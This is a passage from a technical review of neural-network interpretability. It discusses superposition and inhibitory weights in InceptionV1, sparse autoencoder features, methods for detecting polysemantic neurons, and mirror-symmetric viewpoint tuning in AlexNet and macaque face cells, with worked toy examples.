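and sends ½h to the first output and 2h to the second.

| Input | h | First output (correct value) | Second output (correct value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 (1) | 4 (0) |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (0) | 1 (1) |

The second input disturbs the first output only slightly, but the first input causes a large false value in the second output. Another neuron corrects this by firing when x₁ is positive and strongly inhibiting the second output. If it contributes −5, for example, the sum is 4 − 5 = −1 and the ReLU returns the correct value, zero. The inhibition doesn't have to be exact, because the ReLU discards any excess.

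Hamblin and colleagues trained similar networks on six inputs, with 12, 10, 8 or 6 hidden neurons. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output. With fewer, inputs both excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the inhibition kept those outputs off.

They then trained networks to compute XOR for six separate pairs of inputs. For inputs p and q that are 0 or 1, two hidden neurons are enough:

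ReLU(p + q) − 2 · ReLU(p + q − 1).

With one active input, the output is 1 − 0 = 1, and with two it is 2 − 2 = 0. The first neuron acts like "or" and the second like "and". When both inputs are active, the output is tense even in a network with plenty of neurons, because the task itself requires one signal to cancel the other. In smaller networks, outputs for unrelated pairs became tense too.

### Why the weights don't reveal the reason

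Excluding a competitor and cancelling interference can produce the same numbers. In the toy absolute-value network, the second output receives +4 and −5. A detector of right-facing dog heads might also receive +4 from fur and eyes, which heads facing either way have, and −5 from a left-facing snout. The dog detector's +4 is real evidence that fits both cases, while the toy network's +4 is a side effect of storing two inputs in one neuron. Someone who saw only that x₁ inhibits the second output might conclude that x₁ is evidence against x₂, although the two inputs are independent.

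To look for interference in InceptionV1, Hamblin and colleagues took 20 random units per layer and selected the images with the largest attributions for each. If many unrelated features share neurons, an image of one of them should excite and inhibit lots of units at once, and the same images should keep turning up. They measured the overlap as

U = (number of different images selected) / (number of units × images per unit).

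U is 1 if no two units share an image and 1/20 if all 20 units have the same ones. U stayed close to 1 throughout the network for the images that most excited each unit, but fell considerably in the deeper layers for the images with the largest attributions. Some images were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 units, and they tended to show one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle.

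This fits the superposition account, but other explanations fit too. An image that strongly activates many channels will produce large positive and negative attributions in any unit that has both positive and negative weights, whether or not features share neurons. In a network with so many dog classes, it may also be useful for many units to receive both excitation and inhibition from a dog's face.

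The two uses can also occur together. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) examines small networks trained to recognize whether a logical formula is true. The paper calls hidden neurons with negative output weights "negative witnesses" because they supply evidence that the formula is false. Two inputs from the same clause tend to have opposite weights into such a neuron, so they cancel when both are on. Inputs from different clauses can together excite the neuron, which then lowers the output. The network needs this because its codes for different clauses overlap, which lets some positive signal through when no clause is true.

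Removing a connection is a more direct test of whether it is useful. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) removed connections between interpretable features in a one-layer language model and measured the change in prediction error. They found helpful and harmful connections at every size. One feature fires on line breaks in computer code. It received similar input from the surrounding text at other whitespace, but a useful group of strong negative weights made it fire less readily there.

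Some connections have no use. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), a preliminary study of toy networks, shows how overlapping features produce accidental connections, which can be as large as the useful ones. A negative weight in a circuit diagram may therefore be accidental.

Removing negative weights can identify the accidental ones, but it can't distinguish exclusion from the cancelling of interference, because losing either would make the network worse. Comparing networks of different widths might distinguish them. In Hamblin and colleagues' experiments, a larger hidden layer eliminated the tension between unrelated features but left the tension that XOR requires. This comparison would be harder to apply to image networks, because the extra neurons in a wider network may store more features.

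### Lateral inhibition in animals

Biologists first found lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring cells suppress each other, in the horseshoe crab *Limulus* and in cats, long before anyone trained a network on photographs. *Application of the SP theory of intelligence* describes recordings that Ratliff and Hartline published in 1959 from one light receptor in the crab's eye, as they moved a boundary between light and dark across it. With the other receptors covered, the cell fired faster in the light. Uncovering them exaggerated the difference at the boundary, because a receptor just inside the bright area has fewer bright neighbours to inhibit it than one further in, while a receptor just inside the dark area has more bright neighbours than one deeper in the dark.

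In the vertebrate retina, separate cells carry the inhibition. *Lateral Inhibition in the Vertebrate Retina* describes how horizontal cells reduce the response of cones to light when the surrounding area is lit. *Retinal Lateral Inhibition Provides the Biological Basis of Long-Range Spatial Induction* (Yeonan-Kim and Bertalmío, 2016) describes such cells more generally as pooling signals from a neighbourhood and sending inhibition back to the cells that supplied those signals.

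The inhibition in InceptionV1's circuits runs only forward, from one layer to the next. The same neuron can excite one unit and inhibit another, without a separate inhibitory cell. A neuron's weights can also depend on what a neighbour detects, as in the hue circuit, whereas the crab's receptors all respond to light and their inhibition depends mainly on distance. The black-white-black pattern of a centre-surround filter has a similar effect to retinal inhibition, but the network produces that effect with different connections.

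Inhibition in InceptionV1 comes from ordinary weights learned in training, but engineers can also add it to a network by hand. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) regulates each layer with a fixed rule, based on the Game of Life, that strengthens or suppresses each unit depending on the activity around it. The resulting network performed much better than otherwise identical networks on noisy images but lost some accuracy on clean ones.

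The visual cortex is a closer comparison, because inhibition there can be specific to a feature. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded from 453 neurons in area V1 and 394 in V4 of macaques. They trained models to predict each neuron's responses and used the reliable models to search 1.2 million photographs. For many neurons, one kind of image raised the firing rate and another, equally distinct kind lowered it.

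These cortical neurons fire at a moderate rate even when the animal looks at a grey screen, so suppression can lower their output without simultaneous excitation. A ReLU unit's output can't fall below zero, but a positive constant can hold it above zero so that inhibition alone can lower it. If the black-and-white detector works this way, it resembles these neurons more than it resembles a curve detector.

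## The car detector spread across dog neurons

Inhibition that cancels interference is only useful if unrelated features share neurons. The original evidence that they do in InceptionV1 is a car circuit, which Olah and colleagues used to introduce superposition as a motif.

### From one car neuron to many dog neurons

A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars. It takes input from detectors of windows, wheels and car bodies in the previous layer, and it responds to windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. Like the circle detectors, it combines parts that have to appear in the right places.

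The next layer, mixed4d, has no dedicated car neuron. Instead, the earlier car neuron feeds several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", which we can take to mean that mixing the features helps the network.

Mixed4c has a neuron for cars alone, so the network had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them again in later neurons that respond to both. They therefore rule out the explanation that these later neurons are an unavoidable by-product of detection steps that overlap too much for the network to separate cars from dogs.

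Olah and colleagues think the network spreads the car feature across dog neurons because this saves neurons. Mixed4d has 528 channels, only 16 more than mixed4c. If it kept a copy of every neuron in mixed4c, it would have just 16 channels left for new features. Using the dog neurons for cars as well avoids the need for a separate car neuron, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

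The circuit is good evidence against entangled detection but weaker evidence for economy, because neurons can become polysemantic in other ways. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) mentions two. Training can accidentally put two features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for both. Features can also be rotated relative to the neurons. For example, two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) each involve both neurons, but they don't interfere because they are at right angles.

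Rotation is an unlikely explanation here because a ReLU leaves no negative activations. If cars and dogs both only raise activations, their directions can be at right angles only if they share no neurons. It is harder to rule out that the mixing is accidental, especially since overlapping features can produce large accidental weights. Cutting the connections from the car neuron to the dog neurons would be a better test. If the mixing is useful, the network should then get worse at recognizing cars. *Zoom In* reports no such experiment.

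The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also requires more than shared neurons. It defines features as in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. The car circuit is evidence of the overlap. Olah and colleagues assume that later layers can recover the features, but they don't measure how well.

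Neuron 4e:55, one layer further on, fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. According to Olah and colleagues, feature visualization produces a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a blend of them, which rules out the neuron detecting something cats and cars have in common. The slight resemblance of a car's headlights and grille to a face also wouldn't explain why the neuron fires for legs. Olah and colleagues don't trace where its response to cars comes from, so it may or may not be a continuation of the car circuit.

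### Three neurons for four features

An invented example shows how later units could recover a car from neurons that detect dogs. Suppose each of three neurons detects one breed, so that dog 1 produces the activations (1, 0, 0), dog 2 produces (0, 1, 0) and dog 3 produces (0, 0, 1). A car activates all three and produces (1, 1, 1). The next layer reads these activations with

car = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2)

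dog 1 = ReLU(n₁ − ½n₂ − ½n₃),

and it reads the other two dogs in the same way as dog 1.

| In the image | n₁, n₂, n₃ | Car reading | Dog 1 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Dogs 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Car and dog 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |

The readings are correct for one dog or one car. With two dogs, each inhibits the other's reading to 0.5. Three dogs produce exactly the same activations as a car, so the network detects a car and no dogs, and no later layer could correct the mistake. A car with a dog gives a car reading of 2 instead of 1.

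The code depends on the ReLU. A plain weighted sum that gives 0 for each dog must also give 0 for the car, because the car's activations are the sum of the three dogs'. Adding a constant doesn't help, because the output for an empty image must also be 0. Shi and colleagues describe a smaller case, in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU can recover almost all of the variation in both, while any linear readout misses at least half of it.

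The threshold makes the network miss faint cars. If a car activates each neuron by only 0.5, the sum is 1.5, which is below the threshold of 2. Even a car that activates each neuron by 0.8 gives a sum of 2.4 and so a reading of only 0.4.

How often the code fails depends on how rare the features are, which researchers call sparsity. Suppose each of the four features is present with probability p, independently of the others. Any combination of two or more makes at least one reading wrong. Among the cases in which anything is present, the share with two or more features is

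[1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³] / [1 − (1 − p)⁴].

This is 73% for p = 0.5, 15% for p = 0.1 and 1.5% for p = 0.01. The code is nearly useless for common features, but when features are rare it stores a fourth one with almost no loss.

Because the network applies the same weights at every position, the features only have to be unlikely to occur together at the same position. A dog on the left of a photograph and a car on the right mostly activate these neurons at different grid positions. However, the example makes the problem look easier than it is by giving each dog its own neuron. A real dog activates detectors of snouts, ears and fur together, and a car that activated the same combination would look like a dog, so the car's code has to consist of neurons that seldom fire together.

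Using more neurons also reduces the overlap. The cosine of the angle between the car's direction and any one dog's is 1/√3, or about 0.58. If the car activated k such neurons equally, the cosine would be 1/√k, which is 0.1 for a hundred neurons. A layer of n neurons can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

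### What small networks learn

Similar codes appear in trained networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a network trained to pass ten features of unequal importance through five neurons. When each feature was present at least half the time, each neuron represented one feature and the other five features were not represented. When features were present between 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two neurons in a kind of binary code. When features were present less than about 4% of the time, each one activated a different pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs.

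These are the tidiest results, since each network the researchers displayed had the lowest error of 1,000 they trained. But a larger experiment, with 100 features and 40 neurons, showed the same trend. Every neuron represented a single feature when features were present 30% of the time, and all were highly polysemantic when features were present 0.1% of the time.

Many neurons in between had one main feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Almost all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature. If the dog neurons of mixed4d are like this, the photographs that excite them most would show only dogs, and cars would appear only in photographs that excite them moderately.

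The paper also points out that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. We would expect this if rarity allows features to share neurons, because a floppy ear is much less common than an edge.

### Unequal sharing

The three-neuron code uses its neurons equally, but features can also share a neuron unequally. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls this motif "asymmetric superposition". The small network that computes absolute values contained two examples, including the neuron described earlier that computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂).

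Suppose the neuron has asymmetric weights, with r and −1/r on its inputs and 1/r and r on its outputs. Each feature's own signal then reaches its output at the correct strength, since r · 1/r = 1. The first feature leaks into the second output with strength r · r = r², and the second leaks into the first with strength 1/r². The product of the two leaks is always 1, so changing r to reduce one leak increases the other.

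With r = 1, both leaks have strength 1 and both outputs need correcting. With r = 2, the strengths are 4 and ¼, so nearly all of the interference is in the second output, where a single inhibitory neuron can cancel it.

The inhibition is harmful only when both features are present. With the inhibition of −5 from the earlier example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 give h = 2.5. The second output receives 2 · 2.5 − 5 = 0 instead of the correct value of 1, so the first feature has erased the second. The first output is 1.25 instead of 1, a much smaller error. Like the three-neuron code, this arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together.

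If the car circuit contains the same motif, a car activates the dog neurons only weakly, and a later car unit amplifies this signal with large weights. Dogs would then strongly excite the car unit, so something that fires for dogs but not cars would have to inhibit that unit. The weights into later units could confirm this, but *Zoom In* does not trace the car feature beyond mixed4d.

### What sparse autoencoders found in InceptionV1

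If features overlap, examining neurons one at a time will miss some features. Sparse autoencoders are instead trained to find the features' directions, usually with a penalty on activity to keep the number of active features small.

Gorton trained such autoencoders on the first five layers, using about 5 billion activations and dictionaries with two to eight times as many features as there were neurons. For mixed3b she used only the 5×5 branch, which contains most of the curve detectors. The branch's 96 neurons gave 768 features.

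Some of these matched the known curve neurons, and others filled the gaps between them. Gorton confirmed this using the same kind of drawn arcs as the Distill researchers. She also found a neuron, mixed3b:376, that detects object boundaries and prefers fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and one for fur, both with the same orientation.

The responses to drawn arcs make the curve results more convincing than the usual evidence for such features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A regular series of responses to arcs would be less likely to arise by chance, but Gorton did not compare her features with random directions. She also presents them as examples, not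 as a systematic survey.

When she trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, many features were spread over several branches of the layer, though she had expected each to stay within one. Even the most concentrated features, which included the curve detectors, had only about 80% of their positive weight on the 5×5 branch. An autoencoder trained on one branch can therefore miss part of a feature.

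Bozoukov, whose autoencoders found the left-facing and right-facing animal features, therefore trained on whole layers, using about a billion activations for each. The dictionary for mixed4d, the layer across which the car feature is spread, had 8,448 features. Features for parts of animals had roughly 40% to 60% of their weight on the 5×5 branch, although this branch has only 64 of the layer's 528 channels. Colour features were concentrated in a 1×1 branch. The animal features represented animals in particular poses in mixed4b, and particular species in the deeper layers mixed4d and mixed4e.

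Bozoukov's examples are not a full inventory and don't include cars, but the same method could test the car circuit. One of the directions for mixed4d should represent cars, and its largest entries should be for neurons that mainly detect dogs. If many of those neurons are in the 5×5 branch, the car feature should be there too.

### Telling a union from a polysemantic neuron

The pose-invariant dog head detector and 4e:55 are both multifaceted, a term that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. Only 4e:55 counts as polysemantic, because its inputs are unrelated. Whether inputs are related is difficult to measure.

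Several researchers have tried to measure polysemanticity from a neuron's inputs. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) look for channels that matter for two image classes. They calculate how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to the response and average these contributions for each class. If the cosine similarity between the two sets of averages is below 0.5, they count the channel as polysemantic.

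Channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47. Sorting its incoming weights splits it into one channel for each. On average over all the channels split this way in the layer, the first new channel had 114% of the original activation for its own concept and −9% for the other, while the second had 125% and −21%. The two responses depend on different inputs.

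But so do the responses of a union. In the dog-head circuit, let each pathway contribute 1 to the final unit when a head faces its way, and let the parts of the head contribute d directly. The contributions are (1, 0, d) for a left-facing head and (0, 1, d) for a right-facing one, and their cosine similarity is

d² / (1 + d²).

This is below 0.5 whenever d is less than 1, so the test would classify the unit as polysemantic unless the direct routes were at least as strong as the pathways. Hesse and colleagues would avoid this mistake in practice because they compare classes, and dogs of one breed belong to the same class whichever way they face.

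Methods that group images without using classes lack this protection. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) groups the 100 images that most excite a neuron by the contributions of the previous layer. The images for one ResNet-50 neuron split into lipsticks and boars, which are plainly unrelated. Those for another split into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, so one could argue that the neuron simply detects white spots.

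*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses similar groups to divide a neuron into subunits. Each subunit gets a share of the neuron's incoming weights, and the shares add up to the original weights, so the network's behaviour doesn't change. On DINOv2, a vision transformer, accuracy stayed at 84.3%, whereas other methods lost up to 7 percentage points. The subunits scored 65 on a measure of how similar each unit's top images are, compared with 36 for the original neurons and 57 for the best sparse autoencoder.

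This would only partly solve the problem for the car. Bağcı and colleagues treat each neuron separately and note that subunits of different neurons may represent the same concept. If twenty dog neurons carry the car feature, their method could produce twenty car subunits, while a sparse autoencoder could combine them into one direction with some error. Their method would also split a union if the cases used different inputs.

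In their pruning study, Hamblin and colleagues examined a filter in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet that responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. For each kind of image, they kept the connections that mattered most and removed the rest. As they removed more, the terrier circuit lost its response to cylinders well before its response to terriers, and the cylinder circuit did the opposite. The two circuits had little in common after the first layer. When the researchers divided the same images at random instead, the circuits were almost identical.

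This rules out a hidden pattern that terriers and cylinders share. But when the researchers did the same with a detector of concentric circles, the circuits for arcs at two different angles shared less than a tenth of their connections. Responding to different parts of a circle does not make a circle detector polysemantic. Separate inputs therefore show that the network computes the cases separately, which it may do whether or not they are related.

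That leaves the meaning of the cases and their use in later layers. Meaning is partly a matter of description, since with some effort we can find a heading that covers almost any two things. Use is easier to define. The total input that case A sends to a later unit j is

E_j(A) = Σ w_ij · a_i(A),

where a_i(A) is the activation of neuron i for that case and w_ij is its weight to unit j. If the cases form a union, E_j(A) and E_j(B) should be similar for the later units that rely most on the shared neuron. If the neuron is polysemantic, other neurons should make them different. In the three-neuron example, n₁ contributes 1 to the reading of dog 1 whether the image shows dog 1 or a car, and n₂ and n₃ cancel that contribution for the car.

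For 4e:55, the network uses the difference in meaning, since it has to distinguish cat faces from car fronts to assign them to different classes. No class depends on the direction a dog's head faces, but some later units may use that direction to some degree, through the features in mixed4c that preserve it.

### A hard case: the double curve detector

Mixed3b:359 fires for curves in two very different orientations. In terms of meaning, it could be either kind of neuron. Both cases are curves, and the network merges other related cases, such as edges of opposite polarity. But a neuron for curves in general would fire for every orientation, and curves in just two orientations are not a natural category.

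Later units should treat the two curves differently, because a circle detector looks for each curve in a different place. A signal that could mean A or B is misleading evidence in both places. Other neurons can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the double detector D gives 1 for either curve, while a neighbouring curve detector N gives 0.4 for B and 0 for A. Then ReLU(D − 2.5N) is 1 for A and 0 for B. The network could therefore use one neuron to fill two gaps in its family of curve detectors.

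Gorton's autoencoder split the neuron mainly into three features, one for each of the two curves and a third that responded to both. She suspected that the third was an error of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity. As the penalty increased, the third feature's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose.

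This favours the polysemantic reading. If A and B produced the same activations throughout the layer, one double feature would describe both, and splitting it would not reduce the penalty. The split makes sense if other neurons respond differently to the two curves, so that each curve has its own direction. The split shows that later units have the information to distinguish A from B, but not that they use it.

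The weights into mixed4a could settle this. For each circle detector there, one could calculate the grids of weights from the A and B features. If the detector uses the neuron as a union, the two grids should look alike. If it uses A and B as separate curves, the grids should be rotated copies of each other, like those of the ordinary curve detectors.

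## Mirror views and object size: invariance in other networks

Researchers found InceptionV1's unions by reading its weights. Studies of other networks have mostly found an invariance in the responses first, then looked for what produces it. This section covers two examples: AlexNet, which responds similarly to the left and right profiles of many objects, and ResNet18, a later image classifier with channels that seem to respond to one pattern at two sizes.

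### An index of mirror symmetry

Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues rendered 225 three-dimensional objects, 25 in each of nine categories, for *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (2024). They showed each object to AlexNet from nine angles, from left profile (−90°) to right profile (+90°). AlexNet has five convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers in which every unit receives input from the whole image.

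For each object and layer, they defined the distance D(j, k) between views j and k as one minus the correlation between the layer's activations for the two views. If the n views are in order from left to right, view n + 1 − k is the mirror image of view k. The index is then

index = correlation between D(j, k) and D(j, n + 1 − k), over pairs of views,

averaged over the objects in a category. They left out the frontal view because mirroring does not change it. The index is high if a layer distinguishes a profile from a half-profile but treats left and right alike.

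An invented example with four views shows how it behaves. The table gives the distances from the left profile in two different layers.

| Layer | Left profile | Left half-profile | Right half-profile | Right profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View-specific | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mirror-symmetric | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the view-specific layer, distance is proportional to the angle between the views, and the index over all sixteen pairs is about −0.81. In the mirror-symmetric layer, the index is exactly 1. A layer that responds the same way to every view has an index near zero, because its distances are all small and vary only by chance. A low index can therefore mean either that a layer is sensitive to left and right or that it is insensitive to viewpoint.

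### Which objects show the effect

In AlexNet, the index depended on both the kind of object and the kind of layer.

| Objects | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, chairs, airplanes, tools, animals | Below 0.1, sometimes negative | Above 0.6 |
| Cars, boats | High from the first layer | High |
| Fruits, flowers | Low | Low |

Farzmahdi and colleagues attribute the differences to the objects' shapes. A face has one plane of symmetry, so its left and right profiles are roughly mirror images, but neither is symmetric itself. Cars and boats also look similar from the front and the back, so even their side views are nearly symmetric, and simple early filters can respond to both sides in the same way. Fruits and flowers look much the same from every angle, so there is little difference between views to measure.

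In an AlexNet with random weights, the index stayed roughly constant from layer to layer, so the jump at the first fully connected layer depends on training. Baek and colleagues had reported in 2021 that some individual units in untrained networks have mirror-symmetric responses. Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed this but found that the earlier criterion also classed many asymmetric units as mirror-symmetric. With a stricter criterion, the first fully connected layer had more than twice as many mirror-symmetric units after training as before.

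### Averaging over positions

The proposed mechanism has two steps. Training first produces channels whose activation maps are mirrored when the image is mirrored. If a(x, y) is a channel's activation at horizontal position x and vertical position y, measured from the centre, its activation for the mirrored image is

a′(x, y) = a(−x, y).

The network then pools by averaging over positions. Since a′ contains the same numbers as a in a different order, the two averages are equal. The pooled value can still differ between a profile and a frontal view, but not between left and right.

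AlexNet's first fully connected layer has a separate learned weight for every channel and position instead of computing an average, so training might have found a special combination of weights that matches left with right. To test this, Farzmahdi and colleagues replaced the layer with a plain average of each channel over the image. The index was very similar, so the learned weights are not necessary for the effect. The layer's weights had also become highly symmetric in training, which would make its sums insensitive to mirroring, much as averaging does.

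The researchers repeated the measurements in six other networks with convolutional or similar layers, including VGG16, ResNet50, the more recent ConvNeXt, and HMAX, a shallow model of the visual cortex. In all six, the index was highest at a fully connected or pooling layer. A vision transformer did not show this pattern.

The transformer's result is what we would expect if pooling is important, since transformers of this type usually classify an image from a single special token instead of averaging over positions. But they also lack the usual convolutional layers, so we can't tell from one such network which difference matters. A transformer that averages over its image patches would be a better comparison.

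One of the six, VGGFace, had a low index although it was trained only to identify people's faces. In their reply to reviewers, Farzmahdi and colleagues attribute this to the task. The average distance between views of the same face was 0.70 in VGGFace and 0.93 in VGG16, a similar network. The average distance between different faces seen from the same angle was 0.84 in VGGFace and 0.58 in VGG16. Training had made VGGFace less sensitive to viewpoint and more sensitive to differences between people, so its low index is partly a sign of greater invariance.

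### Mirrored maps are not mirrored pairs

Farzmahdi and colleagues call the mirrored activation maps equivariant, but in a narrower sense than the one used for families of mirrored detectors. Each channel's map must match a flipped copy of its own earlier map, rather than of a partner channel's map.

The difference matters because averaging over positions can't merge mirrored pairs of channels. Suppose a layer has five positions in a row and a nose produces an activation of 1 at one of them. The table gives the averages for a channel that responds to noses facing either way, and for a pair of channels that each respond to one direction.

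| Average activation of | Left profile | Right profile |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for both directions | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Channel for left-facing noses | 0.2 | 0 |
| Channel for right-facing noses | 0 | 0.2 |

A channel that responds to both directions has the same average for both profiles. With a separate channel for each direction, the averages still depend on which way the nose points, and a later unit would have to add the two channels together to remove that difference. Averaging removes only the positions of features. Since it was enough to produce a high index in AlexNet, the last convolutional layer must already treat many left-facing and right-facing features alike.

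To follow this through the network, Farzmahdi and colleagues correlated the activations for a mirrored image with the mirrored activations for the original. The corresponding score in Bruintjes and colleagues' study of rotation was the self-match, which a perfect mirrored pair would fail. In AlexNet, the correlation for left-right mirroring rose through the convolutional layers, while it was lower for top-bottom mirroring and lowest for quarter turns. The rise also appeared with ordinary ImageNet photographs, so it was not an artefact of the rendered objects.

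This rise could come from successive layers merging left-facing and right-facing features, as the dog-head circuit does, but a channel also scores well if it detects something symmetric, such as a wheel. Farzmahdi and colleagues did not trace the weights that produce the channels, so their study doesn't establish whether AlexNet contains separate pathways that join.

They found that the responses depended mostly on small details. For each object, they selected the most mirror-symmetric units in the first fully connected layer, kept only the quarter of the object's pixels that contributed most to those units' responses, and moved the remaining pieces to random places. The index was largely unchanged.

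The test shows that the units mostly ignore how the pieces are arranged. This appears to favour the simpler design for recognizing dogs, in which a jumble of parts is enough, but the pieces kept their orientation, as in Sietzen and colleagues' shuffled pictures, so the units could still depend on earlier channels that detect each piece in two directions. The test also concerns a layer that combines the whole image, whereas InceptionV1's dog-head detectors are in a layer that still has a grid of positions.

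### The effect of the labels

Real objects and photographs are symmetric in many ways, so it is hard to tell from AlexNet alone what makes training produce mirrored maps. Farzmahdi and colleagues therefore trained four small networks with the same architecture on different data and tested them all on the rendered objects.

| Training data | What the network had to do | Mirror symmetry for faces |
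|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Recognize animals and vehicles | Considerable |
| House numbers | Recognize digits | Very low |
| House numbers, half of them mirrored | Give a digit and its mirror image the same label | Considerable |
| The same mirrored and unmirrored images | Give a digit and its mirror image different labels | Very low |

The last two rows are the most informative because the training images were identical and only the labels differed. The network became mirror-symmetric when the labels required it to ignore the difference between left and right, and training on mirrored images was not enough by itself. The symmetry extended to faces, although the network was trained only on digits.

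Training on symmetric objects here means training on categories that include their members' mirror images, even if the objects themselves aren't symmetric. A category containing both a 7 and its mirror image is one example. The category "dog" is already symmetric in this sense, since photographs of dogs facing left and right have the same label. The CIFAR-10 network developed the effect without artificially mirrored copies in its training data.

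The index measures a layer as a whole, so the experiment shows when mirror symmetry arises but not which connections produce it. Comparing the weights of the last two networks could identify those connections. If the network with shared labels builds unions, it should have units that add the two versions of a stroke, while the network with separate labels should keep the versions apart until the end.

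### Face cells in macaques

Farzmahdi and colleagues tried to explain an observation in macaques, whose brains contain several patches of cells that respond selectively to faces. *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning* (Leibo, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes three stages that Freiwald and Tsao recorded in 2010. A typical cell in the middle patches, ML and MF, responds most strongly to one orientation of the head. In the next patch, AL, a cell that responds to one profile also responds to the opposite profile but not to a frontal view. In the last patch, AM, cells' responses depend only weakly on orientation.

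AlexNet has a similar sequence. Farzmahdi and colleagues compared distances between images in each layer with distances between the same images in the recordings. The middle patches most resembled the last convolutional layers, and AL most resembled the first fully connected layer. They also split each layer's activations into a part that mirroring leaves unchanged and a part whose sign it reverses. The unchanged part accounted for nearly all of the resemblance to AL and AM, while the sign-reversing part contributed more to the resemblance to the middle patches.

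Leibo and colleagues had proposed a different mechanism, in which a cell learns from a face that turns from one profile to the other. Let w be the cell's weights, x(θ) the image of the face at angle θ, and R the operation that mirrors an image. Because the face is symmetric, x(−θ) ≈ R·x(θ), and the training images come in mirrored pairs. Under a particular learning rule, Oja's rule, the weights become a principal component of these images, one of the patterns that best describe how they vary. Leibo and colleagues prove that mirroring either leaves such a component unchanged or reverses its sign, so

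w · x(−θ) ≈ w · R·x(θ) = ± w · x(θ).

In Leibo and colleagues' model, a single set of weights gives sums of opposite sign for the left and right profiles. If the cell squares the sum, it responds equally to both, so the model doesn't need separate left-facing and right-facing detectors to merge. The energy model of complex cells also uses squaring to discard a sign.

Leibo and colleagues' account requires this specific learning rule and exposure to faces, whereas the network trained on digits needed neither. Farzmahdi and colleagues also point out that the model is symmetric only about the centre of the image, while AL cells tolerate changes in position. However, Leibo and colleagues can prove that their rule produces the symmetry, but the results for convolutional networks come from simulations. Neither account shows that mirror symmetry is a necessary step towards full invariance, which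 earlier models reached directly from single views.

### Could brightness explain the symmetry?

Brightness and contrast can also make left and right profiles appear equivalent. If they cause a frontal face to produce a stronger overall response than a profile, the strength of the response depends on how far the head has turned but not on the direction. Revsine, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Model for Discordant and Concordant Results in Human Neuroimaging Studies*, found such differences in brightness and contrast in two widely used sets of face photographs.

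Revsine and colleagues showed the photographs to an eight-layer model with random connections and no training. Its early layers received input mostly from one side of the image, and later layers combined the two sides. When they measured distances by correlation, the layers appeared view-specific with almost no exceptions. When they first subtracted each unit's average response, or used straight-line distances instead, the later layers appeared mirror-symmetric. Results from brain scans of people looking at faces depended on the method in a similar way. They conclude that earlier findings of mirror symmetry in human brain scans are inconclusive, but think this problem is unlikely to explain the recordings of single cells in AL.

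The warning applies to AlexNet too, because Farzmahdi and colleagues also subtracted each unit's average before computing correlations. They had equalized the brightness and contrast of their images to prevent the problem, and they found the same trends without normalizing the units.

Ramirez, Katti and Bandettini (2025), in *Understanding visual symmetry-related responses in brains and machines*, reply that the images still contain such differences. They also argue that equalizing whole images is ineffective, because trained networks rely more on features near the centre. Two images with the same overall brightness and contrast can therefore still affect the network with different strength.

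This objection casts doubt on how much of the index reflects real tuning to viewpoint. It is weaker against the comparison between the two networks trained on mirrored digits. Both saw the same test images, so a flaw in the images alone can't explain why only one became mirror-symmetric. The flaw would have to interact with something the labels changed.

A more general problem is that the distances themselves can differ between equally useful codes. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four ReLU neurons whose preferred angles are evenly spaced around a circle. If all four preferences shift by an angle φ between 0° and 90°, the similarity between the responses to two stimuli 90° apart is sin φ · cos φ. This is 0 when φ is 0° and 0.5 when φ is 45°, although both codes are equally useful for any task that treats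 all angles alike.

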